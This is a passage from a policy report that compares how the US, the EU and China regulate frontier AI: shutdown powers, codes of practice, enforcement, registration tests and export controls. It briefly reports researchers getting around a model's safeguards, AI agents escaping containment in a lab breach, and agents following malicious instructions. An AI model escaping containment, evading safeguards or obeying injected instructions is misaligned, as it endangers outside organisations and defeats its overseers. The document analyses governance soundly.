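What happened to Fable 5 is the best argument for involving a judge. Researchers at Amazon reportedly got around the model's safeguards and made it do cybersecurity work it was supposed to refuse. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* describes what followed. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to cut off foreign users, including its own employees. Nobody publicly disclosed a specific threat. Anthropic replied that other available models could already do the same things, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. An anonymous White House official told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of begging the company to cooperate.

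A judge would have had to hear both sides and consider whether Fable 5 was any more dangerous than its competitors. That review matters more because the Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which made the government's motives harder to trust. Anthropic agreed in a private settlement to look for security risks, coordinate with officials on future models and report malicious activity, but this left no ruling for the next company in the same position to consult.

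The objection to requiring the government to go to a judge first is that judges know little about AI and may be slow. The evidence may also be inside the company's systems, so the government could struggle to prove its case in time. In most other dangerous industries, regulators can act before a court hears the case. For example, the FAA can ground an aircraft and the NRC can shut a reactor. Acting first is better for a threat that might kill people within days, because a company can recover from a mistaken pause of a week.

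FRONTIER takes the same approach but makes the company wait too long for a full court review. A provisional order could last 45 days, more than twice as long as the Fable 5 shutdown, and in that time the company could go to court only on constitutional grounds. Letting a judge review the order after a week would remove much of the danger of abuse while still letting the government act almost as quickly.

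When the court gets the case, it will mostly ask whether the Secretary acted reasonably, rather than decide for itself whether the model is dangerous. The quality of the decision therefore depends on the agency. FRONTIER would create an Under Secretary for AI Security to write the rules and license evaluators, with panels of experts to advise on licences. But the Commerce Secretary only has to consult this official before a decision and can ignore the advice. The Secretary must also prepare a technical assessment before making a finding, but only if the department has already published methods for one, so a Secretary could avoid the assessment by not publishing any.

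Commerce is also an awkward place for this power, because its main job is to promote American business. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of the current Secretary, Howard Lutnick, influenced his decisions in a chip-smuggling case. An investigation doesn't establish wrongdoing, but this one shows why people might hesitate to leave the decision to one political appointee. The Sanders–Casar bill would avoid the conflict by giving the power to a separate agency advised by a board of AI experts. But advanced development would have to wait while the agency hired people who could test frontier models.

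### Do the rules protect the companies that ask for them?

Economists have a standard reason to be suspicious when a big company asks for regulation, which is that the company may gladly accept the cost of complying if it keeps smaller competitors out of the market. If a new law costs each company $20 million a year, that is 0.2% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue and 40% for one with $50 million. A licensing requirement is even harder on newcomers, because they can't sell anything until they get a licence.

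FRONTIER addresses much of this objection with tiers. The duties to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit start only when a company has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The licensed evaluator requirement starts at $5 billion of revenue and $10 billion of spending. A supporter quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, says that this lets smaller innovators build technology instead of dealing with red tape. Large developers must register before they develop or operate a frontier model, but registration is not really a licence because the bill gives officials no grounds for rejecting a proper application.

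The compute threshold may still be a problem for small companies, because it counts the compute used in a model's original training plus any later changes. A start-up that lightly adapted someone else's huge open model might therefore become a "frontier developer", with a duty to publish reports and disclose incidents. The sponsors probably didn't intend this, and it would be easy to fix.

The objection is stronger against the Sanders–Casar bill. The agency's reviews could easily become a licensing requirement, and during the pause a company already selling a strong model would keep its customers while nobody could train a better one. The bill might therefore protect OpenAI, though its sponsors probably do not intend that.

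Anthropic and OpenAI have obvious reasons to prefer rules they helped shape. But the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that industry groups, along with civil-society and labour groups, opposed the Great American AI Act, FRONTIER's forerunner. More of the industry would presumably want regulation if it simply served the industry's interests. A bigger worry is that companies will ask for a federal law mainly to override stricter state ones.

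### The bargain over state law

According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill to pre-empt state AI laws, and Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced Mythos, whose hacking ability persuaded her that federal rules were urgent. Their June draft would pre-empt state laws for three years, an idea that had already caused Trahan considerable trouble, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could override three state laws on frontier developers.

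FRONTIER's pre-emption is narrower but has no end date. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers over catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. They could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and set conditions for their own purchases. It is unclear whether SB 53 would remain in force. It would if "new" means newer than the federal law, but probably not if "new" means additional to it. In return, state attorneys general could sign up to receive companies' reports and sue for federal penalties.

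Companies want a single set of rules because complying with several is expensive and because two states can impose incompatible requirements. So far, state requirements are mostly compatible. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the laws and bills in California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts share their main priorities. This overlap makes a national standard easier to write, but it also weakens the complaint that companies face a patchwork of state rules.

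AEGIS would override state and local rules on the same three subjects. In June Anthropic wrote that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". That position is consistent with the override only if AEGIS is a strong law, which its critics dispute.

Trahan has since been reworking FRONTIER so that it would pre-empt only weaker state laws, according to Politico reporting cited by Lau and colleagues. The July text gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. If a state required a report within 24 hours, the July text would probably override that deadline, but the new version would leave it in place. In practice, developers would then follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement.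 Obernolte has not yet signed on.

### After the November elections

None of the three proposals is close to becoming law. FRONTIER has been in two House committees since 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and the Sanders and Casar bills are also in committee. Anthropic's text is a draft. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 expires, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

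They will be doing so in a very different Congress. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for Republicans, and a 56–44 majority in the Senate. That is still not enough to legislate alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and the President can veto whatever passes. Congress can override a veto if two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber agree. If every member votes and every Democrat is in favour, the numbers are:

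| Vote | Needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes in the Senate. Several Republican senators, including Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn, already want Congress to act, and he cites polling in which almost 80% of Republicans would keep safety rules even if they slowed development. President Trump has dismissed the people calling for a slowdown as "negative forces", so he would almost certainly veto anything like the Sanders–Casar pause. Wiblin thinks Congress is much less likely to override a veto, unless there is another shock at least as big as the Hugging Face breach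 or the rules are so weak that they hardly matter.

If Trahan weakens FRONTIER's pre-emption, she will please Democrats, whose votes can get the bill through the House, but she may lose Republicans whose votes she would need to override a veto. Wiblin suggests putting some measures into bills that a president finds hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill or the ones that fund the government. More money for CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, could pass that way, but a power to shut down a company's model would be much harder to include.

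## The European Union's code of practice: rules drafted with companies, academics and civil society

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can already order a company to restrict a model or take it off the European market, while Congress is still debating who should be able to stop a dangerous model. The Commission's power comes from the 2024 AI Act, but most of the detailed safety rules are in a code of practice. According to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts developed the code with input from more than 1,000 others, including AI companies, academics and civil-society groups.

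This arrangement is a form of co-regulation. Lawmakers set a broad, binding duty, people outside the legislature work out how companies can meet it, and a public authority approves their text and enforces the duty. Unlike under the voluntary commitments in the United States, a company that rejects the code is still bound by the law.

### What the Act requires

The Act's duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, took effect on 2 August 2025. Every provider must document its model, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

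Providers of the most advanced models have further duties. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, the same figure at which Sanders and Casar would pause training in the United States. The provider must then:

- test the model, including by attacking it;
- assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model and the machines it runs on from attackers.

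According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a company must notify the Commission once it knows it is developing such a model. Some oversight therefore begins before release, but the company needs no licence and decides for itself when the model is ready.

A duty to "assess and reduce" risk is also vague. One developer might think a week of tests by its own staff was enough, while another might hire outsiders to test for three months. The code is supposed to settle questions such as how much testing is enough and who should do it.

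### Three drafts and a final text

In July 2024, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these duties, invited people to take part. It appointed the 13 experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and company governance. One of the chairs was Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has often warned about the technology's dangers. Participants could comment, but the chairs decided what to write.

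| Text | Published | Time for written comments |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | Two weeks |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | Four weeks, including Christmas |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | Less than three weeks |
| Final code | 10 July 2025 | None |

The opening consultation drew almost 430 submissions, according to the European Commission's *Kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place online*. The chairs were due to finish the code by May 2025 but finished more than two months late.

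Companies that build general-purpose models also had their own workshops in each drafting round, where they could talk directly with the chairs. The European Commission justified these meetings by saying that the code was mainly addressed to these companies. The chairs did not plan to invite civil-society groups or businesses that build on other companies' models until the third round, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*.

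### Who has to let outsiders test a model?

The duty to use outside evaluators changed considerably between the first draft and the final code. The Act requires testing but does not require outside evaluators to do it. An explanatory passage mentions "internal or independent external testing" as appropriate.

In the first draft, the chairs proposed that independent experts assess the most advanced models before and after release, "as appropriate". The third draft required providers to get an outside assessment before release unless the new model was sufficiently similar to one already shown to be safe.

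Companies wanted a less demanding code. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google and Meta, complained that outside risk assessments were burdensome. Many AI researchers and civil-society groups wanted a stricter code, and a group that included Nobel laureates publicly urged the Commission to keep mandatory third-party testing.

The final safety chapter still requires outside testing, with two exceptions. The first again covers a model similar to a safe one. A slower, less capable version of a model already on sale might qualify, but a new model much better at hacking would not. The second applies if the company searches early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds none. The company can then go ahead without them, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk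 is acceptable.

The researchers therefore kept the principle, but companies got exceptions to it. The second exception could matter a lot because qualified evaluators are scarce. The code also lets a company choose its evaluator, so it does little to address the conflict of interest that made Gujarat's pollution auditors too lenient.

After release, providers must give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with few safeguards. This helps researchers who could not otherwise afford to evaluate the model or get permission to do so.

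### Too close to industry, or too hard on it?

In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, complained that model providers had privileged access to the chairs. Some members of the European Parliament made a similar complaint about the final draft in a letter quoted in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. They asked why Parliament had not been consulted on significant changes when most providers had reportedly received the full text.

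The complaint about access is well founded, since the Commission openly gave providers extra meetings. It is harder to show what the companies gained from them. In the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs dropped numerical performance indicators, which would have made it easier to measure compliance, though they tightened the reporting commitments. They also moved discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights to a list of risks for providers to consider, to the anger of civil-society groups. The final code names four risks that every provider of an advanced model must assess:

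- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over a model;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

Providers must still consider fundamental rights when they look for other risks, but they have more discretion over the result. However, outside testing stayed in the code despite industry opposition, so the companies did not get everything they asked for.

Companies complained that the code went beyond the Act. CCIA said the final version was still too prescriptive and put a heavier burden on those who signed. The complaint was fair on outside testing, which the Act merely allows but the chairs made a normal requirement. But a rule that only repeated the Act would have left companies guessing what the Act meant, and a company that dislikes the code can try to comply with the Act in another way.

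### Who signed, and what it changes

By September 2026, 21 organisations had signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the safety chapter, objecting that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far.

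Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list of signatories either.

Signing the code creates no new legal duties, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. It mainly changes how a company proves that it obeys the Act. A company that signs can show that it follows the code, which the Commission has accepted as adequate. Meta, which did not sign, has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are good enough. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

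Companies that sign the code can still be investigated. OpenAI and Anthropic, the first two companies to face questions about specific incidents, had both signed it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission had no power to enforce the duties in their first year. It relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which officials discussed risk assessments with the companies, and it still prefers to start there. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to go further:

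1. **Information.** It can formally request documents and fine a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
2. **Evaluation.** If the answers are not enough, it can demand access to the model and test it, or have experts do so.
3. **Orders.** It can require the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. **Fines.** The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

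The 3% figure applies to any company with turnover above €500 million. A company with turnover of €30 billion could owe up to €900 million, roughly what it would owe after defying an order under the FRONTIER Act for three months. The Commission can require a company to let it examine a model, whereas British and American testers need the company's permission.

So far it has used only the power to request information:

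| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 August | First requests, to about 10 companies on safety and about 20 on copyright and training data |
| October | Further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' attacks on outside organisations |
| Early December | Officials are assessing the replies |

The date of the first requests comes from Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests on 26 August. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, later said they had gone to Chinese as well as American companies. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, she added that officials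 had enclosed guidance on how outside evaluation should work, so the AI Office is still working out the details of the evaluation duty that the chairs and companies argued over.

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI companies to "get their house in order" and mentioned a possible model recall (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). OpenAI and Anthropic had by then handed over some documents voluntarily. The AI Office sent its October requests after finding these documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026).

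On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that people familiar with the matter expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Proceedings could cause trouble with President Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

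The AI Office may have too few people to use all its powers. In July, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. A think tank cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The FAA office supervising Boeing was also small, and it missed the company's change to MCAS, but the AI Office can at least test a model itself.

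### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

The Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers think this puts the Hugging Face breach outside the Commission's authority, because the breach began in a test and mainly involved an unreleased model.

A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* takes a different view, saying that officials would not apply the rules during testing. The Act would apply if a model escaped and affected the European market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. That would be an odd rule, since a company's duty to prevent an escape would begin only after a model had escaped.

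The wording of the duty itself gives the Commission a better argument, because providers must reduce systemic risks that may stem from the "development" of an advanced model, as well as from its sale or use. Bloomberg's sources suggested that officials could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The argument is weaker for a research model that nobody plans to release than for one that a company has sold or intends to sell, and a court may eventually have to decide how far the exemption goes.

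If the companies' lawyers are right, the EU's strongest powers, much like a release licence, would not cover models that a developer is still testing internally. The Commission could recall a model that millions of people use, but it could not require the developer to secure the laboratory where it tests its next model.

### When a seat at the table brings influence

Civil-society groups and companies commented on the same three drafts, but the companies also learned between drafts what the chairs were thinking and could explain which proposals they would resist. Access to information matters most late in the process, when a small change of wording can create an exemption and few people have time to notice.

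**Funding** determines who can use that information. A large AI company can assign lawyers and engineers to a long technical draft for two weeks. A small charity may have one person covering all of European technology policy, who may be away if the draft arrives over Christmas. Public grants for groups with a recognised role would help. Longer deadlines would also help and would require no money, though they would slow the process.

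None of the thousand participants had a vote on the code. It is not obvious that they should have, because an organisation could have gained votes by sending more delegates or setting up friendly groups. It would have been easier to introduce a duty for the chairs to give reasons for their decisions. American agencies that write binding rules must respond to significant comments, and a court can strike down a rule if they do not. The chairs described the feedback in general terms, but they had no similar duty to explain why they had rejected a particular proposal.

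Companies could also refuse to sign, which gave them a power that no procedure could give the other participants. The code would have been of little use if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all rejected it, so the chairs had to keep them reasonably happy. When the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders left the process in 2025, complaining that the draft did not protect access to reliable information, the drafting went on without it. The Commission could put pressure on companies in turn, because the Act lets it impose common rules if a code is late or inadequate. The drafters need to concede less to get signatures when that threat is more believable.

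Outside experts have a stronger position in enforcement. In June 2026 the Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 people, mostly academics, who serve in a personal capacity and declare their interests. Bengio is a member. Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* describes two powers that the drafting groups lacked, though the Commission still decides whether to act when the panel uses them. A simple majority can formally alert the Commission to a dangerous model, which allows officials to demand information, test the model or require changes. A third of the members (20 people) can authorise a request for the Commission to seek documents from a company.

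According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel has already affected an investigation by contributing questions to the October requests. In those requests, officials asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case of a model breaching containment, any effects on the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

Organisations have a weaker role, through a separate Advisory Forum of 174 members from academia, civil society and industry. The forum advises on matters such as technical standards but cannot issue a formal alert. A union worried about an AI company's secret testing would therefore have to persuade the panel or the AI Office to take up its concern.

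## China: private AI companies under state direction

China's registration system lets officials try out a public AI service before its release, a check that neither the European Union nor the United States requires by law. The companies that build these services, such as Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Z.ai, are mostly private. The state steers them through registration, small shareholdings, public money, national plans and informal instructions.

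### Registering a public AI service

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Companies and researchers who develop or use a model without offering it to the public are exempt.

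The Measures give few details of the procedure. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous article based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024, pieced together roughly these steps:

1. **Algorithm filing.** The company describes its algorithm to the regulator. This is mostly a formality.
2. **Self-assessment.** The company tests its training data and its model, and writes a report.
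3. **Model filing.** It sends the report to the regulator with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for labelling data.
4. **Official testing.** It gives the provincial office test accounts. If officials dislike the answers, the company retrains the model and they try again.
5. **Publication.** The regulator adds the service to a public list.

A business that only builds on a registered model goes through a simpler local registration. Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, estimates that the full model filing takes three to six months and the local registration two to three.

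The list grew from 64 services at the end of 2023 to 302 a year later, according to Cui (2025), and to 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026 the total was 1,245, plus 955 applications built on registered models, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

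In September and October 2026, the regulator added 133 services and recorded a change to only one existing entry. Companies update their models far more often, so they probably never resubmit most updates to officials. Under the national standard, companies should repeat their own assessment after an important update.

### What the test questions cover

That standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks and calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with a minimum number for each risk:

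| Kind of harm | Risks | Minimum per risk | Minimum in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political and public-order content, from calls to overthrow the socialist system to pornography | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial wrongs, such as revealing trade secrets | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Harm to individuals, such as defamation or loss of privacy | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Wrong or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine | 2 | 20 | 40 |

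These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the company decides what the other 870 are about. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. The company also cannot train on a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy", and at least 96% of the training data sampled in a manual check of at least 4,000 items must be acceptable.

The standard also tests refusals, using two more banks of at least 500 questions each. The model should refuse the questions in the first bank, and Tech Jacks Solutions says it must refuse at least 95% of 300 questions to pass. It should answer the questions in the second bank, which cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups. A company therefore can't pass with a chatbot that refuses every political question.

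None of the 31 risks is specifically about biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping its developer's control. Some broader ones, such as endangering national security or someone's health, could cover a request for a nerve-gas recipe. The standard's forerunner, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), advised companies to pay attention to long-term risks, including models that might deceive people or copy themselves, but included no test for these risks.

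Adding a few questions about weapons would not fix this, because a model could fail all of them and still reach the 90% average needed to pass. If 20 of the 2,000 questions were requests for help with a pathogen, complying with all 20 would lower the model's score by only one percentage point.

### Registration or licence?

Scholars disagree about whether this system amounts to licensing. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who cites lawyers' observations that many firms now only register their assessments with local offices. It also quotes Matt Sheehan, who says regulators made registration work like a licence by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. The interviews mostly support Sheehan, at least for public chatbots in 2024. One lawyer said a company can't really fail, since it can always adjust the model and try again, but some may be stuck doing this for a long time.

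Penalties for violating the Measures range from warnings and correction orders to suspension of the service. Officials can also have foreign services blocked. There is some evidence that companies take the rules seriously. When China introduced rules on human-like AI companions in July 2026, some big platforms suspended their role-play features, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*.

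Much less is known about routine enforcement. The regulator publishes successful filings but not failed ones, so outsiders can't tell how many companies gave up or whether well-connected ones had an easier time. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre that translated the standard, doubts that officials can enforce the standard's stricter parts when companies are competing so hard and releasing models so fast.

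Companies also helped weaken the rules before they were final. The April 2023 draft of the Measures covered every generative AI service, including those used only by businesses. Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime objected, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, and three months later the final text covered only services offered to the public.

### Golden shares, money and informal instructions

A "golden share" is a very small stake, usually about 1%, that gives a state investor rights an ordinary 1% shareholder would not have. In 2021 state investors, including a fund linked to the CAC, bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. A state investor took a similar stake in one of Alibaba's media subsidiaries in 2023.

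The main purpose of golden shares seems to have been control over news and video. A director appointed through a golden share can also learn about a company's AI plans early and object to them, but there is no public information on whether any director has changed how a company trains a model. The state also doesn't hold a golden share in every AI developer.

**Investment funds** give the state a more conventional kind of influence. In 2024 China set up its third national chip fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), and in early 2025 it added an AI fund of about 60 billion yuan. Cities invest too. In March 2025, funds backed by Hangzhou took part in a funding round of more than 1 billion yuan for Z.ai, then called Zhipu.

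Subsidised computing helps companies that cannot afford their own chips. In 2025 Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of vouchers for companies to spend on computing power. Some provinces reportedly offered data centres cheaper electricity if they used Chinese chips.

The central government uses national plans to tell local officials and state banks what to support. The 2017 plan aimed for China to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set a target of 70% adoption for AI agents and smart devices by 2027. The government is also a customer of AI companies. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025) encourage government offices to use AI for paperwork, surveillance and forecasting, without recommending particular suppliers.

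Informal instruction is the hardest form of state direction to study because it usually leaves no document. One recent exception began in July 2026, when officials met AI companies to discuss restricting exports of advanced models, according to RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026). Trivium China, a research firm, says the companies were Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. On 16 October the government published proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies.

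Under the draft, a company would need a licence to export the core technology of a model that met any one of three conditions, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains:

- The company trained it with at least 10^26 operations. No released Chinese model was thought to have reached this.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Four Chinese models had.
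- It ranks in the world's top 10 on measures such as performance, use or safety.

The last condition gives officials a lot of discretion because the draft doesn't name a ranking. Technology that is already public is exempt, so a company has a reason to publish its next big model before the rules become final. Comments were due by 15 November, but companies have had to register these exports since the day of the announcement, according to National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026).

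### DeepSeek

DeepSeek shows how several of these levers can affect a company that the state did not build. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. The company had no publicly known state investor when its R1 model made it famous in January 2025.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting between Xi Jinping and leading entrepreneurs in February 2025. The company had completed its filing by 31 March, according to CGTN's *346 generative AI services registered with China's cyber authority* (2025). The questions officials asked its chatbot and the number of attempts it needed are not public. DeepSeek is also one of about 40 organisations that drafted the national standard, which includes a test that applies to its own product.

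Officials reportedly encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei instead of Nvidia's. After repeated technical problems, DeepSeek reportedly went back to Nvidia chips for training. If the reports are right, this informal request delayed a frontier model more than the registration system did.

Registration is also weak evidence of how safe DeepSeek's models are as agents, because a model can pass a review of political content and discrimination and still follow malicious instructions. CAISI found that agents built on a DeepSeek model were far more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on American models, though the downloadable model it tested may behave differently from the filtered chatbot that Chinese officials saw.

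### Frontier safety in 2025 and 2026

Chinese officials now discuss catastrophic risks much more than their binding rules address them. The standards committee TC260 released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that it showed growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control. The committee published version 3.0 a year later, and the regulator itself has flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology, according to briefings by Wagner and Lindblad (2026) of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. The frameworks are guidance, so a company can ignore them without breaking the law.

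Xi mentioned loss of control over AI in a speech in July 2026, but officials do not all share the concern. In November 2025 a think tank under the industry ministry ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority, according to Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China. Contributors to DigiChina's *Forum* were unsure whether the talk of restrictions in summer 2026 came from worry about AI systems or about foreigners getting Chinese technology.

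The draft export controls come closest to a hard rule on dangerous capabilities. Colville explains in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that they would ban exports of AI that is very good at writing malicious code, breaking out of a sandbox (an isolated test environment) or copying itself. A company could still build such a model and use it in-house. For example, the main model in the Hugging Face breach would have been legal to train under these rules, though hard to export.

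In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese firms pledged to test their models for severe threats and be open about the models' abilities and limits, according to the Carnegie Endowment. DeepSeek did not join a second round of pledges in 2025. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that no Chinese company had kept the promises it made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, though compliance elsewhere was also patchy.

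In August 2026, Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking skills, on safety grounds. (Weights are the trained numbers that let anyone run a model.) Concordia's Gabriel Wagner, quoted in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, believed this was a first for a Chinese lab. Z.ai admitted it could not control what people did with the weights after publication, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used Z.ai's previous model to investigate the July breach after American models refused to help.

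The regulator might struggle to test for such dangers even if it wanted to. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that in both China and the United States, the bodies with authority are not the ones with the skill to evaluate frontier models. China's counterpart to the Western safety institutes, set up in 2025, has an uncertain role at home. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thinks the government backed it mainly to take part in international discussions.

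### Who else has a voice

Scholars have the best access of anyone outside business and government. Universities helped draft the national standard alongside companies and a police research institute, but no union, consumer group or charity is listed as a drafter. Three groups of legal scholars have proposed AI laws, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, and the government has adopted none of them. Zhang Linghan, the lead author of one proposal, also helped draft the standard, where she has probably had more effect. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* finds that many academic debates on AI have had little influence on policy.

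Ordinary people can comment on draft rules and complain to the regulator about a service. They have nothing like the Cambridge review board, and China does not allow independent unions. Concordia runs its own tests of frontier models and publishes the results, but it has no power over the companies.

### Control and rapid progress

Supporters of regulation can point to growth under the Chinese rules. China had 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, about 2.4 times as many as a year earlier (Zhang, 2026, *China's generative AI users hit 602 million in 2025*). Several Chinese models are close to the best American ones. Both facts are good evidence against the claim that any check before launch will cripple an industry.

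China's AI industry is poor evidence about regulated development. The 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI exempt research and internal use, so Chinese labs could train any model they wanted while regulators processed their filing for a public chatbot. Nobody knows how fast the industry would have grown without the rules. Chinese developers still have less computing power than American ones, but a shortage of advanced chips explains that much better than the filing requirement does.

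Critics see a system built mainly for censorship. HRIC (2026), a human-rights group, stresses the extensive political and ideological controls on generative AI in China. The test questions support this view, since the list of risks begins with calls to overthrow the socialist system and does not name weapons. Companies also face vague rules. *The Straits Times* expects the export proposal to add to the uncertainty in an industry already subject to strict content controls and licensing (*China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026).

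An American or European government could adopt some of these methods, such as test accounts for officials, a public register and a penalty for models that refuse too often. The exception is the political questions, which an American court would almost certainly strike down as a violation of free speech. Tests for hacking or escape would be much more likely to survive a legal challenge.

Other countries would find it harder to copy the regulator's freedom to keep telling companies to try again without explaining why. Chinese companies can sue a government agency in theory, but the courts answer to the Communist Party, and a company that needs approval for its next product has little reason to sue. In a country with independent courts, the regulator would have to publish its criteria, give reasons and defend them on appeal. That would make the process fairer and probably slower. American officials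 have also shown some preference for an informal approach, with their unpublished review framework and the sudden export controls on Fable 5.

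## A single government-led or allied AI project

China's government steers many AI companies that still compete with one another. A centralised project, run or led by governments, would end most such competition. Nobody has yet built one for AI, so arguments about it rest on proposals, a few precedents and much guesswork.

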